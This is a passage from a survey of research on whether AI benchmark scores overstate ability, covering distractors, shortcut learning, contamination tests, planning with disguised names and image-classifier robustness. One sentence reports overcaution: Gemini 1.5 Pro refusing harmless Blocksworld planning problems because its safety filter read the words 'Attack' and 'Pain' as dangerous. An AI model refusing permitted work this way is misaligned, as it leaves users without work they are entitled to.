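Models have made less complete progress at ignoring irrelevant text. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) gave one of Jia and Liang's random sentences to ELECTRA, a small model, whose F1 score dropped from 86 to 71. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) ran a harder test with whole fake paragraphs and questions that require combining several facts. On 250 such questions, GPT-4's F1 score fell from 91.1 to 77.0 when the researchers added four fake paragraphs. GPT-4 held up better than the other models tested.

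Misleading passages reduce accuracy more in longer texts. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions accompanied by many unhelpful passages. As the share of especially misleading passages rose from zero to 80%, accuracy fell from 89% to 84% in texts of about 4,000 tokens and from 87% to 62.5% in texts of 128,000 tokens. In the longer texts, more than half of the drop had occurred by the time the share reached 10%.

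*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (November 2026), a report on a newer model, found that irrelevant documents cut accuracy on factual questions by 30–40% compared with giving the model no documents. The prompt may have made the drop larger, because it included four worked examples whose documents did contain the answer, and these could have led the model to take the next answer from its documents too. Training on questions with irrelevant documents reduced the drop to 10%. Unlike Jia and Liang, the developers do not report whether the improvement held for other kinds of distractors.

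Overall accuracy can also understate the problem. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) points out that irrelevant text can change a model's individual answers without changing its overall score much. If text added to a hundred questions spoils five right answers and happens to correct five wrong ones, the score stays the same even though ten answers have changed.

### Shortcuts in current models

Two studies from 2026 suggest that particular words still strongly influence newer models. *Caliper* (2026) replaced the nouns in questions about causes and hypothetical events. Nine leading models lost an average of 29.6 points on the CRASS benchmark and 18.0 on e-CARE. The models probably relied on familiar words, but that is not always a mistake. Someone asked what would happen if a glass fell needs to know that the object is a glass.

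Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted all the nouns from inference items and measured how much of their above-chance accuracy language models kept. The seven models that answered without reasoning first kept 36–70% on MultiNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI, whose writers had tried to fool models. For four open models, accuracy held up no better on items whose premises appeared in public training data than on the rest, which is evidence against the explanation that the models had memorized MultiNLI.

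Talman and Chatzikyriakidis then tested items that no model could have memorized. They took premises from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026, and had two other language models write hypotheses, some in the style of MultiNLI and some without its best-known clues. Volunteers checked the answers. When the researchers removed the nouns, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MultiNLI-style items than on the others. When they instead deleted words such as "not", which carry many of the clues, the advantage reversed. Current models can therefore pick up the same kind of artifact that fastText exploited in 2018. But the experiment doesn't show that they rely on such clues when the sentences are intact, because a model without the nouns has to guess from whatever remains.

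A model that has a shortcut may also have the ability it was supposed to lack. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Robin Jia of the 2017 SQuAD study, tested six open models on completing sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ...". The models preferred the right answer over a wrong one in 92–97% of the positive sentences but only 45–58% of the negated ones, where guessing would score 50%. A typical mistake was saying that an animal that cannot fly is a bird.

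Yet in at least 95% of cases, adding the negation shifted the model's preference toward the right answer, though often not far enough. Zhou and colleagues traced the problem to components in the later layers that promote words associated with the topic, whether or not the sentence negates it. Disabling some of those components raised Llama 3.1's accuracy on negated sentences from 50.5% to 67.8%. The model was already processing "not" correctly in its earlier layers, so its original score understated what it had learned. The models tested were mostly small and from earlier generations, and they had to answer without reasoning first.

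The broader prediction that models trained this way will always depend on some shortcut remains unresolved. In 2026 tests, models are still distracted and still sensitive to surface clues, but few of these tests include the strongest reasoning models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's study included one reasoning model, Grok 4.7. Unlike the other models, it kept a similar share of its accuracy on ANLI (38%) and MultiNLI (43%) when nouns were removed, so it seemed to gain less from MultiNLI's clues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis advise caution about this result, which comes from only 400 items per benchmark.

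## Altered and newly written math and reasoning problems

Even without using shortcuts, a model can score well if its training data included the test problems. Between 2022 and 2024, many researchers argued that this contamination accounted for much of language models' apparent success in math and reasoning. The cautious ones claimed only that it had inflated particular scores. Others thought the models could do little but recite, matching each new problem to a familiar one and copying its steps. If so, the models would fail on problems that didn't resemble any they had seen.

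Developers try to keep benchmarks out of the training data by deleting passages that share long runs of words with a test item. This misses paraphrases, and outsiders usually cannot check for leftover test items because most companies keep their training data private. But they can alter the existing problems or write entirely new ones, and see whether scores drop. This comparison is fair only if the altered or new problems are no harder than the originals.

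### A fresh set of grade-school problems

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested for contamination of GSM8K by having people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the same style. The writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time, aimed for problems that took a set number of steps to solve, and could not use language models. The researchers then discarded problems until the answers matched GSM8K's in size.

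GSM1k was tested on people to check whether it matched GSM8K. When 19 annotators tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. In 15-minute trials, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems, so GSM1k was no harder for them.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% |
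| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% |

The largest drop was 8 points. The Phi and Mistral families lost accuracy at almost every size, while the strongest models lost almost none. But gaps of a few points depend partly on the prompt. With different worked examples, Llama 3 8B's gap shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3, while the gap for one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro grew from 0.5 to 3.5.

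Zhang and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test set, since models tend to assign higher probability to text they have trained on. Models that assigned it higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops did not assign the text an especially high probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that graded solution steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that information about GSM8K solutions leaked that way. Developers can also overfit to a benchmark without training on it, for instance by releasing whichever version of a model scores highest.

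The leading models may have shown no gap because their developers filtered the data better, or because the models had learned enough arithmetic reasoning that leaked answers no longer helped. Zhang and colleagues favor the second explanation because Mistral Large showed no gap but Mistral's smaller models did, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for only one model.

The results therefore show scores inflated by a few points for a number of smaller models, but not for the best models of 2024. Even the models with large gaps were doing more than recalling answers. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved half of them, and it could not have memorized any.

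### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

A defender of the recitation view could reply that GSM1k problems are new only in their details, so a model might have memorized the usual methods and filled in the numbers. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested this possibility by keeping the reasoning in 11 tasks the same but changing a rule that most writers take for granted.

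Their clearest example is addition in base 9, which has no digit 9, so "10" means nine. To add 25 and 16, you first add 5 and 6 to get eleven. That is one nine with two left over, so you write 2 and carry 1. The answer is 42, whereas in base 10 it is 41. A model that knows how to carry should be able to do both, but one that has mostly memorized base-10 sums will do much worse in base 9.

A model might also fail because it misunderstood the new rule. For each task, Wu and colleagues therefore added an easy question that checked only this, such as which number comes after a given number in base 9. These are GPT-4's results when they told it to think step by step:

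| Task and change | Usual rule | Changed rule | Understood the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition, in base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Predicting a program's output, with lists numbered from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Logic, with premises that contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
| Placing objects on a map, with directions rotated 180° | 98.0% | 9.0% | 100% |
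| Guitar chords, with the lowest string retuned | 42.5% | 25.8% | 100% |

Accuracy fell sharply on the altered problems, though most were about as hard as the originals. Models also did better when the changed rule was more common, scoring higher in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11.

Some of the changes make the problems harder. Base 11 needs an extra digit, and a musician asked for a melody in an unusual key may recall it in the familiar key first and then convert it. People would probably do worse under the changed rules too, at least under time pressure. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that people would manage with enough time.

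A follow-up test by Wu and colleagues weakens the claim that GPT-4 was only reciting memorized answers. After 16 worked examples, its accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%, and in base 8 it reached 99.9%. There are 5,184 possible sums of two two-digit numbers in base 9, so 16 examples could not have supplied the answers. GPT-4 must have had some general procedure for addition that the examples helped it apply. Wu and colleagues also found that, across models and problems, higher accuracy under the usual rules tended to go with higher accuracy under the changed ones. They conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist.

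*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) attributed such results to how developers train language models. A system trained to predict the next word should do best when the task is common and the correct answer is likely text, even if neither affects the logic of the problem. One test used rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "stay" becomes "fgnl". Decoding it takes the same steps whatever the message says. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words.

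This experiment avoids the main weakness of the base-9 test, because an improbable message is no harder to decode letter by letter than a probable one. It shows that GPT-4 was partly guessing the message from what people usually write. McCoy and colleagues still thought it remarkable that a next-word predictor could decode rot-13 at all.

In 2024 the same researchers repeated their tests on o1. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. It still did better, and needed fewer reasoning steps, when the task or the answer was more probable. Their claim that training on text would leave a lasting preference for the familiar held for o1, although the preference reduced its accuracy less than it had reduced that of earlier models.

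### New numbers and an irrelevant clause

The most widely discussed test of this kind was Apple's *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, October 2024). The researchers turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the same 100-question test. They ran these on 25 models. They also made versions with extra conditions, and one called GSM-NoOp, which adds to each problem a statement that seems relevant but does not affect the answer.

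In one GSM-NoOp problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two more conditions | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
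| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed that language models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead copy reasoning steps from their training data. Their evidence, which varies in strength, was the lower scores when the numbers in problems were changed, the variation among the 50 versions, and the steep drop on GSM-NoOp.

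The drop with new numbers is small for most models and could be partly due to sampling error. A model that solves 80% of such problems on average will get between 72 and 88 right on most tests of 100 questions. Desi Ivanova and two colleagues raised this objection in 2025. Mirzadeh and colleagues report the objection as being that the original analysis treated the score on the 100 original problems as exact, although it is also an estimate from a sample. They concede that their results are not statistically significant under Ivanova's assumptions.

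The same reasoning applies to the variation among versions. If a model answers each of n questions correctly with probability p, independently of the others, chance alone gives its scores a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p) / n).

For Gemma 2 9B, with p = 0.791 and n = 100, the binomial formula predicts a standard deviation of 4.1 points. The observed figure was 3.0, so the scores varied less than predicted. Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that the formula is wrong for a true reasoner, whose score should hardly vary at all, because someone who understands a problem will solve it whatever the names are, and someone who does not will keep failing. They have a fair point about consistency, since Gemma did solve some problems with one set of names and fail them with another. But a model can be inconsistent without reciting, just as a student can be inconsistent by making careless mistakes.

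The new numbers were also slightly larger. Gemma 2 9B got 98.9% of its individual calculations right on the original problems and 98.3% on the new ones. On a problem with four calculations, that difference would lower the chance of a correct answer from 95.7% to 93.4%, which accounts for about two points of the model's eight-point drop.

Adding irrelevant statements to the problems lowered GPT-4o's score by 32 points and o1-preview's by 15, drops that sampling cannot explain. Jia and Liang had shown a similar effect in reading comprehension seven years earlier. Worked examples did not reliably help, even when they solved the same problem without the extra statement. The interpretation is less certain, because people also assume that a speaker mentions things for a reason. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. Subtracting the donated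 items is a mistake, but a person might well make it, and Mirzadeh and colleagues give no human scores for comparison. Other errors are harder to explain this way. When a problem gave today's prices and mentioned that prices had been 10% lower last year, o1-preview used last year's prices to calculate the customer's bill.

The narrow claim, that these models were easily misled by irrelevant statements, held up. The paper's own table already gave reason to doubt the claim that they could not reason. A model that only copied familiar solutions should have struggled as the problems grew longer, as the small models did, but o1-preview scored 94.0% on problems with two added conditions. The paper also suggested that more training data would not improve reasoning in language models generally, but the evidence was thin. It came from a small experiment in which training Phi-3.5 on moderately hard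 problems did not improve its results on harder ones.

### Planning with the names changed

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University made a similar argument about planning, which means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) based its tests on problems that planning researchers had used for decades. In one of these, Blocksworld, the planner rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time, and may only pick up a block with nothing on top of it. A program can check whether a plan works, so nobody has to judge whether an answer sounds sensible.

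The benchmark also includes disguised versions, which keep the rules and change only the words. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), from the same group, prints one of them. Picking up a block becomes "Attack". It requires "Province", "Planet" and "Harmony", which stand for the block being clear, the block being on the table and the hand being empty, and it results in "Pain", which means holding the block. Another version uses random strings. An ordinary planning program is unaffected by any of this, because it uses the rules and ignores what the words mean. (Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer, apparently because its safety filter took all the attacking and pain for dangerous content.)

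Early models did much worse when the problems were disguised. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-3 and a version trained to follow instructions each found the optimal plan for at most 8 of 600 disguised problems. The researchers suggested that the models relied on the meanings of words rather than on abstract reasoning. Newer models got better at the ordinary problems but not at the disguised ones. By October 2024, Llama 3.1 405B solved 62.6% of ordinary Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks but only 0.8% of the disguised ones, according to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024). No model of this type reached 5% on the disguised problems.

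The same researchers then tested o1-preview, which solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of those with misleading words and 37.3% of those with random strings. But it solved only 23.6% of ordinary problems that needed at least 20 steps. When the goal was impossible, it recognized this in only 27% of cases and wrote out a plan anyway in 54%. A standard planning program solved every solvable problem in the main test, taking about a tenth of a second for each.

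Later reasoning models did better on much harder problems. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, updated 2026), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. They gave each model the tasks once with ordinary names and once with every name replaced by a random string.

| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random strings |
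|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a prize-winning planning program | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of the ordinary tasks than the planning program and nearly as many of the disguised ones. Recognizing the original puzzles, which could have let it draw on remembered solutions, does not seem to explain its success. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognized the puzzle behind the random strings, for example by noticing that a task about pushing things around a grid must be Sokoban. But it did so in only four of the eight domains, and with the disguise it solved seven fewer tasks in those four and seven fewer in the other four.

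Kambhampati's group had called ordinary language models "approximate retrievers" and treated o1 as a new kind of system. If that distinction is right, o1's success does not refute the group's claim about ordinary models, and GPT-4.1's failure on every disguised task supports it, although those tasks were very hard. The claim is outdated if applied to language models in general, and *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) also treats the early verdict as outdated.

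The disguise still lowers scores in 2026, mostly for weaker models. *EvoPlan* (2026), a paper on a robot planning system, reports 0% on disguised Blocksworld for language models that write the whole plan directly. Misleading English words were hardest for Qwen3-32B, the open model central to one version of the system. They made its reasoning longer, and it scored above 70% only when the researchers let it reason for longer at each step. A larger open model, gpt-oss-120b, needed less reasoning. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026), the success rate of the language model tested fell from 67.5% to 40.0% as Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi renamed more of the terms in Blocksworld. That model was probably not among the strongest, since o1-preview had solved nearly all of a similar set of small problems two years earlier.

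Gemini 3.1 Pro also reasoned at much greater length on the disguised tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. Current models seem to need less reasoning when the names are familiar, whereas models of GPT-4's generation could barely plan without familiar names.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, several of the Apple researchers behind GSM-Symbolic tested reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They used four puzzles that they could make harder in small steps by adding disks, checkers, blocks or passengers, and compared reasoning models with versions that answered directly, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. The direct models did as well or better on easy puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones. On the hardest puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero. The paper concluded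 that reasoning models delay the collapse but have the same fundamental limitations.

Critics objected that the experiment confused reasoning with the ability to write out a very long answer. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so 7 disks need 127 moves, 10 need 1,023 and 15 need 32,767. The models had to list every move, and one mistake made the answer wrong. If a model makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete the 7-disk puzzle 88% of the time, the 10-disk puzzle 36% of the time and the 15-disk puzzle almost never. Its score would collapse even though it understood the puzzle equally well at every size. Schaeffer and colleagues had described the same effect of all-or-nothing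 scoring.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) added that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, a boat that holds three cannot carry six or more pairs across under the rules, so a model that failed to do it had made no mistake. This objection is correct, although the comment's human author, Alex Lawsen, later described the comment as a joke that had spread further than he expected and that contained errors. Its acknowledgments credit the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing.

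Long answers do not explain all of Apple's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but failed a river-crossing puzzle that needs only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the web contains few examples of larger river-crossing puzzles, so the model had little to recall. The comment's explanation is that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. A simple rule gives the next move in the Tower of Hanoi, whereas a river crossing requires looking ahead and abandoning bad attempts. Both explanations fit the evidence. The reasoning models also began to reason less as the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, even though they had room to continue. The comment's interpretation, that the models had some awareness of their limits, is speculative.

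Later models have solved problems longer than those on which these models failed. Corrêa and colleagues report that GPT-5 produced a valid 1,729-step plan for a task about running elevators, which is longer than the solution to the 10-disk Tower of Hanoi. A checking program verified every step. The collapse in 2025 therefore did not mark a fundamental limit of reasoning models, though some limit on length no doubt remains.

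### Problems newer than the training data

Problems that did not exist when a model was trained leave less doubt than altered problems about whether the model already knew something close enough to help. The organizers of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students, keep each year's six problems secret until the day. In July 2025, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of that year's six, enough for a gold medal, and wrote full proofs in ordinary language. The contest's graders marked Google DeepMind's proofs, and former medalists marked OpenAI's. The models had certainly trained on older Olympiad problems, as human contestants do, but the problems are chosen so that a standard method is not enough.

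FrontierMath is a set of mostly unpublished problems, many of them research-level, that mathematicians wrote for the research organization Epoch AI. When it appeared in November 2024, the best models solved under 2% of them. Benjamin Todd, in an October 2026 review titled *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the top score in September 2026 at 94%. This rise is slightly weaker evidence against memorization than the Olympiad results, because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. It would still be hard to explain the whole rise by memorization.

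An open problem has no known proof for a model to memorize. In September 2026, as Live Science reported, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies, but even with a borrowed method, the agents would still have had to find the proof. In October, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that multiply large numbers in slightly fewer than n log n steps. Most experts had believed this was impossible, so a system that only repeated its training data would have repeated their mistake. These results refute the claim that language models can only recite, at least for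 the strongest systems using enormous amounts of computation. They do not show that a cheaper model answering a routine question no longer relies on familiar material.

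## New photographs for image classifiers

GSM1k tested whether models' scores on old math problems would carry over to new ones of the same kind. Five years earlier, researchers had run a similar test on image classifiers by collecting new photographs for ImageNet. There was good reason to expect lower scores on the new photographs, because classifiers often relied on cues that a person would ignore.

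### Grass and hospital markings

Cows in photographs usually stand on grass, so a program can find most of them by detecting the grass. In their 2020 review of shortcut learning, Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that failed to recognize cows on a beach, and note that a network may label a green hillside with no animals a "herd of grazing sheep". People also recognize an object faster in its usual surroundings, but they do much better than the networks when that context is missing.

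The review also explains how the pneumonia detector that failed at new hospitals had scored well at familiar ones. Scans from a particular hospital could include a metal token, which helped the network identify where they came from, and pneumonia was far more common at some hospitals than at others. Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of scans, and 60% of the scans from one show pneumonia but only 5% from the other. A program that recognizes only the hospital can be right 77.5% of the time, compared with 67.5% for always answering that the patient is healthy, but its rule doesn't help with scans from a third hospital.

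A million more scans from the same two hospitals would leave that rule just as accurate. Geirhos and colleagues therefore warned that larger datasets were not getting rid of shortcuts. Their warning holds if the new data comes from the same places as the old, but it does not apply to data from many more places.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) studied surface texture, which, unlike grass or metal tokens, is part of the object the program is supposed to recognize. They used software that repaints one picture in the style of another to make images with conflicting cues, such as a cat with elephant skin. ResNet-50, a standard classifier, labeled that image an Indian elephant.

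The researchers made 1,280 of these images in 16 categories, using only objects and textures that all four of their networks had classified correctly on their own. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture, and told people that there was no right or wrong answer. The researchers then counted the answers that matched either cue and calculated

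shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture).

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50, trained on repainted images | 81% |

The last row comes from an experiment on what causes the preference for texture. The researchers redrew every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the results. Because the network's design was unchanged, the usual preference for texture must have come largely from the training images.

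Networks can do well on ImageNet's photographs without losing that preference. A network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of most objects, had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of the photographs. On the repainted images, the figure for a network with the same restriction was 10.0%.

Texture is a less obvious shortcut than a hospital token, since an elephant's skin does help identify it. If a network relies on texture, its ImageNet score may be valid but still a poor guide to how well it recognizes sketches or silhouettes. The networks in this study did much worse than people on both, though they had recognized nearly all of the original photographs.

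Later research has found problems with the shape-bias score. It excludes every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture, so a network that chose the shape for nine images out of 100, the texture for one and something else for the other 90 would score 90%. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows that the supposed textures can contain outlines of objects. This is plausible because some of the original textures were pictures of many bottles side by side.

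*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed the conflicting texture from the background of the test images but kept it on the object. This change raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted images had raised it on the standard test. Part of the rise from 22% to 81% after that training may therefore reflect learning to ignore the background.

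These flaws make the exact percentages doubtful, but they can't easily explain a gap as wide as the one between people and ResNet-50. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that ordinary vision networks still mostly followed texture on a reduced version of ImageNet, while networks trained with help from language shifted markedly toward shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports a similar shift from training that imitates how human sight develops. The claim that standard ImageNet classifiers overuse texture was borne out. Anyone who concluded that such networks could not learn to use shape was wrong, since the 2018 paper had already described one that did.

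### ImageNet rebuilt from the original recipe

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested image classifiers on new, ordinary photographs. Researchers had by then been tuning their models against the same ImageNet test images for almost a decade. Each team kept the changes that raised its score, so the field could have fitted its models to those particular images without training on them.

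Recht and colleagues made a new test set, ImageNetV2, by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. They took candidate photographs uploaded in a similar period to Flickr, the main source for ImageNet. They showed crowd workers grids of 48 images and asked them to select the ones that contained, say, a goldfish. For the candidates and some of the original images, they measured selection frequency, the share of workers who selected an image. They then picked ten new images per category with a spread of frequencies matching that of the original images.

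| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors (an older method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

Most models lost between 11 and 14 percentage points of accuracy. On a looser measure, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's top five guesses, the drop equaled about five years of progress.

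Skeptics often cite the drop, but seldom the ranks, which barely changed. A straight line also predicts the new scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points.

A model that scored ten points higher on the old images scored about 11 points higher on the new ones. If researchers had merely been fitting their models to the old test set, the newest models, which came after the most tuning, should have kept the smallest share of their lead on the new images. Instead, their lead grew slightly. Recht and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller images, where each point gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one.

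Chance cannot explain the drop either, because a test of 10,000 images measures accuracy to within about a point. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They also made two other versions of the test from the same pool of candidates, all correctly labeled. Models lost only 3.2 points on average when at least 70% of workers had selected each image, and gained 2.1 points on the images that workers had selected most often. A seemingly minor choice about which photographs to include therefore changed accuracy by about 14 points, and nearly all the neural networks they tested fell within a range that wide.

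Recht and colleagues' results contradict the suspicion that progress on ImageNet was an illusion created by reusing one test set for a decade. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out that tuning added the same few points to every model's score.

### How a careful copy became harder

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching of selection frequencies. They illustrate it with two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. To make the piles match, someone flips each fair coin ten times and keeps only those that land heads every time. About ten out of 10,000 fair coins will pass. These fair coins now have the same record as the rigged ones, but about half of them will land tails on the next flip.

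Most of the Flickr candidates were worse pictures of their categories than ImageNet's, which had already been screened. Only about ten workers had judged each candidate, so some mediocre pictures got high marks by luck and entered the new test set as matches for better ImageNet pictures.

Engstrom and colleagues collected new judgments from 40 workers per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. After correcting for the difference, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, give or take 1.5. The estimate depends on the method, and two simpler corrections left 5.7 and 4.6 points. But the flaw also appears in the earlier data, where the drop grew from 12 points to 14 when Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with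 five workers per image instead of ten.

The new test was harder than its makers intended, so most of the drop is weak evidence that ImageNet scores were inflated. Still, the less typical photographs were a much bigger problem for the models than for people. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people labeled the old and new images about equally accurately.

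### Chairs on their sides

Recht and colleagues tried to change nothing except the photographs. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, deliberately avoided habits that photographers share. People who post pictures online tend to show a chair upright, from the front and in a suitable room. Barbu and colleagues instead paid 5,982 workers to photograph household objects at home, under conditions chosen at random from four kinds of room, three viewpoints and 50 rotations. A worker might have to photograph a chair lying on its side in a bathroom, for example. An animation on the worker's phone showed how to turn the object and where to hold the camera.

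The finished test has 50,000 images of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet categories. On those 113, classifiers trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 points lower than they did on ImageNet's own photographs. ResNet-152 got 29% right. In a preliminary check, seven people correctly identified the objects in the pictures about 95% of the time.

Barbu and colleagues attribute much of the drop to the three conditions they varied. Accuracy differed by about 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 20 between rotations and 15 between viewpoints. These figures are probably too high because the researchers ranked the conditions by the classifier's accuracy separately for each kind of object, then averaged the results. With about 40 photographs of an object in each kind of room, chance alone could produce a gap of more than ten points between the best and worst rooms. Engstrom and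 colleagues found a similar mistake in ImageNetV2.

Retraining provides better evidence that the difficulty went beyond unfamiliar cameras or lighting. On 11 other datasets, retraining a classifier on eight images per category had raised accuracy by about 37 points on average. On ObjectNet it raised ResNet-152's accuracy by ten points, and 64 images per category brought it only to 50%. Ali Borji's reanalysis, *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), found that classifiers did 20–30% better when given only the part of the picture containing the object. Clutter was therefore a large part of the problem, but a gap of at least 15% remained.

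ObjectNet supports a strong version of the inflation claim. An ImageNet score was a fair measure of how well a classifier handled photographs like ImageNet's, but it greatly overstated how well the classifier would recognize the same objects in someone's home. Barbu and colleagues also predicted that the benefits of more data would level off, and suggested that the next big improvement might come from larger changes to network design.

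### Effective robustness

A better classifier usually does better on new photographs too, so a higher score on ObjectNet or ImageNetV2 need not mean that it copes better with change. Taori and colleagues separate the two with a measure they call effective robustness,

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is model f's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the new one, and β gives the accuracy on the new test that is typical of ordinary models with the same standard score. On a graph with the standard score along the bottom, ρ is the model's height above the trend.

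They give an invented example in which model A falls from 80% to 75% and model B from 90% to 76%. Taori and colleagues used a slightly curved line for β, but the line that Recht and colleagues fitted can also serve. It predicts 68.6% for A and 79.7% for B, so ρ is 75 − 68.6 = 6.4 points for A and 76 − 79.7 = −3.7 points for B. B is still the better choice for the new photographs, by one point, but A loses much less accuracy than expected from its standard score.

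Taori and colleagues tested 204 models and found that almost all of them stayed close to the trend. Many had been specially trained to withstand noise, blur or deliberate tampering, but this rarely helped with natural changes such as new photographers and settings. Only training on larger and more varied datasets helped with several kinds of natural change, and it helped only a little. Among the accurate models they highlighted, the best gained 2.1 points. One network trained on 300 million images gained nothing. Training on random fractions of ImageNet changed accuracy but not effective robustness, so the number of images apparently wasn't what mattered. They concluded that reliable performance on real data "will likely require new algorithmic ideas".

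### CLIP

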